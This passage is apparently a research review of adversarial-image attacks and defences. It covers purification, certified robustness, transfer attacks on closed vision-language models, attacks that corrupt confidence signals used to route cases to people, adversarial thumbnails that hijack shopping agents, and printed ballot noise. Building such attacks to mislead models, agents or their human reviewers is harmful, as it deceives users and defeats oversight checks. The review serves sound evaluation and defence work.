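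Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, similar to the best adversarial training. But DiffPure is random and passes the image through many denoising steps, so it breaks RobustBench's rules on randomness and loops. Attacks tend to fail under these conditions because they lack good gradients.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) adapted the attack to DiffPure by computing gradients through a shortened version of the denoising process and averaging them over many random runs before each PGD step. Accuracy fell to about 47%, barely above that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. DiffPure still offers some protection without retraining the classifier, but most of its apparent advantage came from a weak first test.

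Some later work does not use the stronger test. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares purifiers under AutoAttack and reports an average improvement of 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 over the next-best method. Changing the attack can move a purifier's score by more than twenty points, so a difference this small means little.

### Certificates from random noise

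A certificate's guarantee does not depend on which attacks have been tried. The most widely used certification method for large images is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

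Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. The answer then cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The formula comes from the least favourable case, in which the network gives the winning label on one side of a flat boundary and a single other label on the far side. If an attacker moves the image a distance d straight towards that boundary, the winner's probability falls to

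Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ converts the position back into a probability. It reaches one half exactly when d = R. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of labels lets the probability fall faster.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. An attacker who changes the image by a distance of 1 can't reduce the winner's probability below 63%, so the answer stays the same. Because the certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct answer and a large enough radius.

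Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 12.2, more than ten times the example's radius of 1.16. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only three-quarters of a brightness level. But the certificate covers every change of that length, including one concentrated on a few pixels.

Sampling more copies doesn't close the gap. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with the same number of copies would require a σ of about 3.2, and that much noise would obscure the image, since pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

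Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised the accuracy at 0.5 to 71% by placing a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the added noise. Their method resembles DiffPure, but its certificate comes from the vote over many noisy copies, so a stronger attack cannot lower the certified accuracy.

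Networks can also be certified without random noise, for example by limiting how fast their scores can change. If the winning class leads by 0.3, and changing the image by a distance d can reduce that lead by at most d, then no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the prediction. *LipShiFT* (2025) compares several networks built this way on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with a budget of 36/255, usually measured in L2. The best network classified 87.0% of clean images correctly and 82.3% under attack, but this budget would change each pixel's colour values by only about two-thirds of a brightness level if spread evenly over the image.

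For L∞ changes of 8/255, RobustBench lists one network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so the proof is nearly as strong as it could be. But this guarantee came with a clean accuracy of only 44.7%, less than half that of the leading networks, so few people would want to use the network.

### Certificates for rotations

A geometric certificate covers every angle in a range, including those that a grid search skips. DeepG, the system in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), bounds each pixel's value as the angle changes. Suppose a pixel's value rises from 0.2 at 0° to 0.5 at 5° and 0.6 at 10°. A crude bound allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6 at every angle. DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines, such as 0.2 + 0.04θ and 0.3 + 0.04θ, which are 0.1 apart. It then passes the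 bounds for all pixels through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether the correct class is guaranteed the highest score. The bounds loosen at every layer, which limits the method to fairly small networks and narrow slices of the range.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) applies smoothing to the transformation. For a brightness change, the defender adds random amounts of brightness instead of pixel noise, and the formula for R gives a radius in units of brightness. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and p of 0.99, the prediction is certified for any brightness shift up to 0.23. This works because two successive brightness shifts add up to a single shift, provided no pixel value leaves the valid range.

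Rotations don't combine exactly, because each one blends neighbouring pixels. Turning a picture by 10° and then by 5° gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 15°. TSS therefore tests many closely spaced angles and computes how far, in L2 distance, the picture can change between one angle and the next. If the pixel-noise certificate at each tested angle covers that distance, no angle in the range can change the model's answer.

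With this method, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for all rotations up to 30° either way. Engstrom and colleagues' best network kept 56% accuracy under a grid search over combined rotations and shifts. That attack is harder because it includes shifts, but withstanding a grid search is a weaker guarantee than a certificate. The certified rotations include clearly visible tilts, whereas the pixel certificates for ImageNet cover changes far smaller than the usual budgets.

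## Tests on vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues) points out that people use them to check pictures from social media, compare products and moderate content, and that these users assume the model sees what they see. Many of the strongest models are closed, so attackers usually create the altered image using open models and rely on the attack transferring to the closed ones.

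### Pulling one picture's features towards another's

A vision-language model typically contains an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, for the language part to use. The attacker uses open encoders, such as CLIP, as surrogates and chooses a second picture showing what the closed model should report. The search then looks for a small change that makes the first picture's features resemble the second's:

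maximise cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x*)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ is the encoder and x* is the second picture, the target. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original has features (1, 0) and the target has (0, 1), the cosine is 0. A perturbation that moves the original's features to (0.6, 0.8) raises it to 0.8. A person might still see a dog, while the encoder produces features similar to those of a ship. The attack searches for the perturbation with a form of projected gradient descent. It can work on a closed model if that model's encoder has learned similar features, which is plausible for networks trained on similar pictures.

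*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested its attack, AttackVLM, with two kinds of target, the features of a caption and the features of a picture generated from that caption. Matching the caption gave the higher score on the surrogate. But according to *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), AttackVLM showed that matching pictures worked better, and later attacks adopted that method. A high score on the surrogate therefore does not reliably predict success on other models.

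### From AttackVLM to M-Attack-V2

Early attacks worked well mainly on small open models. The attack in *Chain of Attack* (2024) made one captioning model give the chosen description 98.4% of the time, but it worked less well on larger models. Making a large model describe something unrelated to the picture was much easier than making it give a particular description. An attack called SSA-CWA succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard.

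Li and colleagues looked at why targeted attacks failed on commercial models. In some failures the model detected something odd and described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract". Depending on the attack, such vague replies made up 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. The perturbations were spread almost evenly and contained little recognisable detail.

Their own attack, M-Attack, compares varying parts of the picture with the target instead of always comparing whole pictures. Matching whole pictures gave the greatest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the closed models, which again suggests overfitting. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

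Zhao and colleagues first posted M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack, in February 2026 and later added tests on newer models. They had found that two largely overlapping views of the same picture gave gradients almost at right angles, so each step of M-Attack did little to reinforce the last. They attribute this partly to vision transformers' sensitivity to slight shifts. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several views to keep the direction they share, and it uses a steadier target. The table gives success rates at 16/255.

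| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best of three surrogates | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| SSA-CWA | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| AnyAttack | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2, two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

In the last row, a better choice of surrogates added 13 points for GPT-6 Astra without any access to the model, so 60% is not the upper limit.

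Newer models aren't always harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of images with GPT-4o and at least 96% with GPT-5, so the GPT-6 models are a real improvement. But the success rate for Claude rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The older and newer tests used different judges, which could explain some of that increase but probably not all thirty points. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) still describes targeted transfer attacks as having limited effectiveness against advanced closed models, which fits the GPT-6 results much better than the Claude ones.

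### How the researchers judged success

Vision-language models reply in sentences, which are harder for a program to check than a classifier's label. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 pairs of original and target pictures and scored each reply in two ways. In one, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol scores whether the reply carries the target's meaning, and the attack counts as a success if the score passes a threshold. The success rates above come from this method, and GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the models under attack.

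Li and colleagues introduced the other score to reduce subjective judgement. It counts matches with keywords that people had assigned to the target picture. This table shows how often the replies obtained with M-Attack-V2 matched enough of them.

| Model | At least a quarter | At least half | All | Judge's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70% | 48% | 16% | 61% |
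| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 88% | 48% | 97% |

The loosest threshold is too generous. AttackVLM almost never succeeds on these models, yet the replies to its images matched a quarter of the keywords 13% to 17% of the time, presumably by coincidence. The strictest threshold may miss real successes, because a model can describe the target in other words. But the gap between 97% and 48% suggests that many successes on Claude Sonnet 5.5 were partial, with replies that named the target's main object but missed the action or setting.

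Both scores are good evidence that the perturbation put content from another picture into the model's reply. A reply that mentioned both pictures could still pass, so the scores don't show that the model stopped recognizing the original. They also don't measure whether people would describe the altered picture the same way as the original.

The sample is also small. With 100 pairs, the measured success rate could differ by chance from a true rate of 60% by about ten points in either direction. When Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 pairs, the success rate fell to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. A language model wrote the keywords for the 900 added target pictures, but the same judge as before determined the success rates. The larger test gives the better estimate, and its success rates for M-Attack-V2 are still well above those of the earlier attacks, none of which exceeded 36% on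 either model.

### Success at smaller budgets

The headline results use 16/255, a budget at which many people can see the change. Zhao and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, with these success rates for M-Attack-V2:

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
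| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

The 16/255 figures differ from those in the main comparison, where M-Attack-V2 scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. Results that vary this much between tests can't reliably show small differences between models.

The budget affects success rates much more than that variation does. At 4/255, every transfer attack tested succeeded at most 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models, and M-Attack-V2 did no better on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Transfer attacks on these models therefore succeed largely through changes that an attentive viewer has a fair chance of noticing. Grok 4.7 is the exception, since more than half the attacks on it worked at a budget where the evidence on visibility is mixed.

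### Reasoning models and cleaned images

M-Attack-V2 also works against models that reason before answering. It succeeded on 98% of images with OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images. In some cases o3 remarked on suspicious artefacts but still described the target picture. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, where the attack's success rate was 100% at low effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because reasoning in text doesn't change the features the encoder has already produced. They tested the GPT-6 models only at low effort, so it is unknown whether longer reasoning helps those models.

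Processing the image before the model sees it can help more. Zhao and colleagues tried JPEG compression and the diffusion purifier DiffPure. They tested these defences only on older models:

| Model | No defence | JPEG | Light purification | Heavy purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% | 56% | 8% |

JPEG compression barely affected the attack on two of the three models. Heavy purification nearly stopped it, but Zhao and colleagues note that at this strength the purifier comes close to generating a new image, which could also remove details the user wants to ask about. The researchers didn't adapt the attack to the purifier, and adapted attacks have weakened DiffPure before, so the low figures here probably overstate the protection.

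### The same answer with the wrong confidence

An attacker may be able to do harm without changing a model's answer, by making the check on that answer fail. Some systems pass a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026) describes a white-box attack on this confidence signal. Within a budget of 8/255, the attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, without changing a single character of the model's output.

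The researchers tested four open models on three sets of questions about images. They measured how often a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Before the attack, this figure was typically between 0.72 and 0.83 across the twelve combinations of model and question set. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower in all twelve, so wrong answers usually received more confidence than correct ones.

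This attacker knew which answers were correct, which a real one often wouldn't. An attacker who instead guessed correctness from the model's original confidence still pushed the figure below chance, to between 0.26 and 0.46, on the two confidence measures where the researchers could test this fairly.

They also simulated a system that accepts or rejects answers based on their confidence, and set it to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In 8 of the 12 combinations, accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using the system under attack. This rose to all 12 when the attacker targeted the system directly.

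The separate model used to judge the answers was robust only when the attacker had no access to it. Its average score fell from 0.66 to 0.57 when the altered images came from an attack on the answering model, and to 0.29 when the attacker could use the judging model's gradients.

The attack needs gradients and doesn't transfer between models, so it mainly threatens systems built on open weights. Moderate-quality JPEG compression removed between a quarter and two thirds of the attacker's influence over the confidence score.

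To assess visibility, the researchers used LPIPS to compare the attack with harmless edits. The average LPIPS distance was 0.067 for the attack, 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy. They conclude that the attack's change is about as large as a minor edit, and they decline to call it invisible. However, equal LPIPS distances don't guarantee equal visibility, because an attack adds texture that can stand out against a smooth sky, while a slight crop moves existing detail.

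### Agents that act on altered images

An image that would make a chatbot give a wrong description may make an agent take a wrong action, such as buying the wrong product. *MIP against Agent* (2025) showed that altered image patches could hijack agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger test with agents that browse websites.

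The attacker in their test controls a single picture on a page, such as a product thumbnail, and wants the agent to choose that item. The 2,250 tasks covered shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services. Without the attack, the agent completed every task and chose a different item, so each successful attack changed the agent's choice. The researchers replaced the picture only in their own browser and uploaded nothing to the sites.

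With white-box access to the agent's model and pixel changes of up to 16/255, the attack made the agent click the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. On the retail tasks, success was 73.2% at 8/255 and 93.8% at 16/255. One agent went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9% of tasks, about three percentage points below its rate of choosing the wrong item. Agents seldom chose the altered picture when it was irrelevant to the request.

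The attack depended heavily on knowing the model. Pictures built on one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives, such as a later version, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on other model families. M-Attack-V2 transfers much better, probably because its task is easier. It only has to get another picture's content into a description, and encoders from different companies may represent that content similarly. The agent attack has to produce one exact command. All the models in the main agent tests were open and fairly small, so the 91.9% result is weak evidence about agents built on the leading closed models.

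Simple defences again had limited effect:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Han and colleagues also labeled each item on the page with a random code, so that the attacker couldn't predict which command to produce. On retail tasks, this cut attack success to 11.7%, but the agents completed only 15.9% of their ordinary tasks. The researchers suggest that training models to use such codes might make the agents useful again, but it is unclear whether the protection would survive that training.

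### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of image input in which users combine pictures and text to make a forbidden request. Its robustness section covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file redirect an agent. Neither the image-input tests nor the robustness section covers small pixel changes.

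Anthropic summarises the agent safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 as covering malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection. The list doesn't mention altered images, though Anthropic may run tests that it leaves out of its summaries.

Resistance to prompt injection is weak evidence of resistance to adversarial images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test. M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against the same model with more than half of its images. Resisting an injection means recognising an instruction and declining to follow it. Zhang and colleagues stress that an adversarial image contains no instruction, so a model can behave exactly as its developers intended and still answer confidently about something that isn't in the picture.

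## Physical tests and incidents: whether attackers need invisibility

Most of the attacks described so far feed an altered file directly to the model. Many deployed systems instead take their input from a scanner or camera, and an attacker who has to go through one cannot control the exact pixel values.

### Noise on ballot papers

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, a March 2026 study, considers an attacker who has taken over a ballot printer. The attacker adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate's name so that a machine-learning model counts it as filled. A voter who skips the race then appears to have voted for that candidate, while one who picks the opponent appears to have chosen both, and officials may discard the vote. The researchers tested the attack on models they trained themselves, not on any used in US elections.

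They also derive a formula for how many ballots the attacker must alter. If the attacker's candidate trails 48% to 50% in a race with 100,000 voters, altering about 4.8% of ballots gives a 95% chance of changing the winner. The formula assumes the noise always works and officials discard every double vote. About 2,400 discarded votes would presumably attract attention, and people recounting the paper ballots by hand would see the noisy bubbles as blank.

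Six election-security experts looked at printed bubbles altered by six attacks at six strengths, for each of four models. Each expert named the strength they considered undetectable, and the researchers used the most common answer for each attack. The researchers then printed 1,000 bubbles for every combination of attack, strength and model, 144,000 in all, on an office laser printer. They scanned the sheets, cut out the bubbles with software and used another network to remove printing noise. Without an attack, the models classified 97% to 99% of the scanned bubbles correctly.

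The table gives each model's accuracy at the chosen levels, first on the digital images and then after printing and scanning. The SVM is a simple linear classifier, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, and CaiT is a vision transformer.

| Attack | Level | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 16/255 | 50% → 58% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 50% → 54% |
| L1 | 20 | 50% → 60% | 50% → 71% | 0% → 97% | 50% → 50% |
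| L2 | 2 | 50% → 55% | 0% → 95% | 0% → 99% | 50% → 50% |
| L0 | 1 pixel | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| L0 and L∞ | 20 pixels, 64/255 | 100% → 96% | 54% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 100% → 92% |
| L0, adjusted to local contrast | 1 pixel | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 56% → 98% | 93% → 96% |

Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled. An attack often made a model misread every blank bubble as filled while still reading the filled ones correctly, so 50% accuracy can mean complete success for an attacker who only needs to add votes.

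Printing almost completely stopped the L∞ and L2 attacks on the two convolutional networks, although both attacks had succeeded on every digital image. On the SVM and CaiT, the L∞, L1 and L2 attacks mostly still worked after printing. L1 was the most effective printed attack on three models, and L2 was the most effective on the SVM.

The experts' answers varied between models, which the pooled results don't show. Only 10 of the 24 answers for L∞ were 16/255. For CaiT, all six experts chose 4/255 or 8/255, and none accepted an L1 level above 4, though the study used 20. CaiT kept 97% accuracy against the printed L∞ attack at 8/255, and 75% at an L1 level of 4. The L2 result is better supported, because four experts accepted a level of 2 or more for CaiT and five did so for the SVM. So a change that most of the experts judged imperceptible still worked after printing on two of the four models.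 However, the experts were choosing from a range of visible and invisible noise, and nobody measured how often a voter would notice it.

### Why printing and photographing weaken small changes

A pixel attack depends on a precise pattern of tiny increases and decreases. Suppose it changes two neighbouring pixels from 100 to 116 and 84. A lens that blurs them together erases the perturbation by returning both to 100. If the attack had raised both to 116, the blur would have left the change intact. Printers and cameras also add noise and shift the contrast, and the camera records the object at a slightly different position or angle each time.

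Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Camouflage* that Kurakin and colleagues' digital perturbations could still work after being printed and photographed with a phone. Later researchers found this hard when the viewpoint and lighting varied. Cameras in complex surroundings miss changes that are too subtle, so physical attacks usually use large ones.

Reproducing the noise accurately isn't enough to make a physical attack work. In the ballot study, printing reproduced the one-pixel L0 attack with the smallest average pixel error, yet the printed version fooled none of the models. The L1 noise was more effective, even though printing reproduced it less accurately.

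Athalye and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018 called expectation over transformation. The attacker treats everything that might happen between the altered object and the model as a random transformation T, and looks for a single perturbation that works on average:

minimise over δ the average of L(θ, T(x + δ), t) over random choices of T

At each step, the program picks several random transformations, such as a slight turn, a change of size and a change of brightness. It computes the gradient for each and averages the results, so changes that help at only one angle tend to cancel, while those that help at most angles add up. Attackers use the same averaging against defences that randomly transform their input. A perturbation that must work under many conditions generally has to be larger than one built for a single file, because fewer small changes work under all of them.

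The ballot researchers computed their noise on digital images without simulating the printer, so their results show how well ordinary pixel attacks survive printing. An attacker who simulated the printer might do better against VGG-16 and ResNet-20.

Duan and colleagues adapt the idea by optimising for the worst transformation instead of the average. They also allow large perturbations, using the texture of a reference picture to make the changes to a stop sign look like stains, snow or faded paint. Anyone comparing the sign with a clean one would see the difference. The aim is for the sign to look unsuspicious, which is also the goal of most semantic attacks.

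### Searching for real incidents

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports using the keyword "evasion" and six using "adversarial machine learning". In a talk the following year, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

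They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 it had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of them by eye until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple:

- 25 pages changed the style of the company's name.
- 23 blurred its logo.
- 20 cropped the image.
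- 16 left out the company's name.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably didn't use gradients, but acknowledge that they can't prove it without asking them.

This search was poorly suited to finding invisible attacks because people looking at screenshots will miss a change designed to escape notice. The sample also contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have excluded a strong attack that made the detector confidently wrong. The study is good evidence that crude methods work against a deployed image classifier, but weaker evidence that nobody uses subtle ones.

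A broader search had a similar result. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023 for deliberate attacks on an AI component that had caused real harm. Six incidents met all their conditions, and they describe none of them as an invisible change to an image. In one, a hijacked camera feed defeated face recognition in a Chinese tax system, allowing $77 million in fraudulent invoices. In another, different versions of a suicide video got past TikTok's filters. The closest to an imperceptible perturbation was a set of "small changes" to Facebook posts that let COVID-19 disinformation past the site's filters.

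Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and counted only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Published lists of "real-world" attacks can also mislead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that some include tests by academics with no malicious intent, or attacks that would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

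None of these searches found a documented case of an attacker using an imperceptible image perturbation against a deployed system, but they provide little evidence about the years since 2023. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, but relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for it.

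Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that they may have found so few incidents because attacks are rare, victims keep them quiet, reports are stored elsewhere, or the search keywords missed them. Attacks with invisible perturbations may also go unreported because an operator who inspects the image afterwards sees an ordinary picture and may record an ordinary error. Given the absence of reports, such attacks were probably not a common cause of conspicuous harm, but some may still have taken place.

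### The case that attackers can be obvious

Gilmer and colleagues looked in 2018 for a real system whose attacker would have to make a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Their objection would hold even if Lp norms measured visibility perfectly, which Sharif and colleagues dispute. They went through the examples that defence papers commonly gave and asked what a motivated attacker would do instead:

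- **Stop signs.** Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.
- **Number plates.** A driver avoiding traffic cameras can use a spray that overexposes the photograph, or something that looks like mud. These also defeat the people who review the pictures, while a subtle perturbation doesn't.
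- **Cheques.** A bank clerk who compares an altered cheque with the machine's reading will notice the mismatch. A traditional forgery may last longer.
- **Malware.** The author can rewrite the whole program as long as it still works, and has no reason to stay close to an earlier version.

In each case, the attacker can make a large change or choose a different starting point. Some attackers may not need to change anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier.

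Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that fooling an image classifier is only part of the effort an attack requires. Facebook's defence against spam had four layers, which checked for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a model judged the content. A blocked spammer usually couldn't tell which layer was responsible, and the repeated queries that many black-box attacks need could trigger the check for automated behaviour. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said similarly that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature.

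Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion.

### When someone else is looking

Some attackers have to get past a person as well as a model. Gilmer and colleagues describe people trying to enter a building where cameras check faces and guards watch for suspicious behaviour. A good disguise would work better for them than patterned glasses that fool only the camera. The disguise must look natural, but it doesn't have to preserve the wearer's appearance, because the guards have no original face to compare it with.

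The ballot attacker is more constrained, because the official layout fixes the starting point and every voter can compare the altered bubble with the untouched ones beside it. This comes close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. But the attack is still hypothetical, and someone who controls a ballot printer may have simpler ways to disrupt an election.

People spreading fake photographs also have to deceive viewers and evade any software that checks whether a picture is AI-generated. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tested three such detectors in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. With pixel changes of about 3/255 to 4/255, the detectors generally did no better than chance at separating generated images from real ones. The attacks remained effective after compression and blurring. The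 researchers call the changes imperceptible based on LPIPS and SSIM scores, but did not test this with people. By LPIPS, the more effective of their two attacks was also the more noticeable. Viewers who never see the unaltered fake have nothing to compare the picture with, so it only has to look unsuspicious.

Attackers can hide a change from people without using gradients. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winning pair and an individual who placed third relied on their knowledge of web pages. The individual finished in 12 days, while the pair took 42 days but sent about half as many queries.

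Some criminals also want their changes to be invisible. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes a campaign found by researchers at the security company Barracuda. The senders filled their emails with harmless text that recipients couldn't see but filters would read, a modern version of the spammers' trick of adding innocent words. The added text can be as long as the sender likes, so a limit on the size of the change would be a poor model of the attack.

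### Small changes as a test of the model

Another argument for small budgets is that a network that fails after a one-level change has a basic fault, whether or not anyone exploits it. Ian Goodfellow takes a similar position in a footnote to the 2018 critique, which he co-wrote. He considers research on small perturbations useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks work, and thinks it may later help with security.

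According to the same paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced Lp limits in 2014 as an easily scored toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues argue that they haven't. They tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the best defence against small L∞ changes, by altering only the background around each digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network misclassified every one. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors, usually within about six attempts.

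Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors about the test set attack. They treat a model with more errors as easier to attack. He replies that attackers care whether they can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. One signed gradient step meets those conditions on most undefended networks, even though the images it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

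NIST's 2025 taxonomy leaves room for both kinds of work, since it allows for visible perturbations and also accepts worst-case testing.

Whether a defence that lowers accuracy on clean inputs is worth using depends partly on how often attacks occur. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of the kind tested. Incident databases can't show what percentage of a real system's inputs are attacks, because they leave out ordinary inputs and attacks that nobody noticed.
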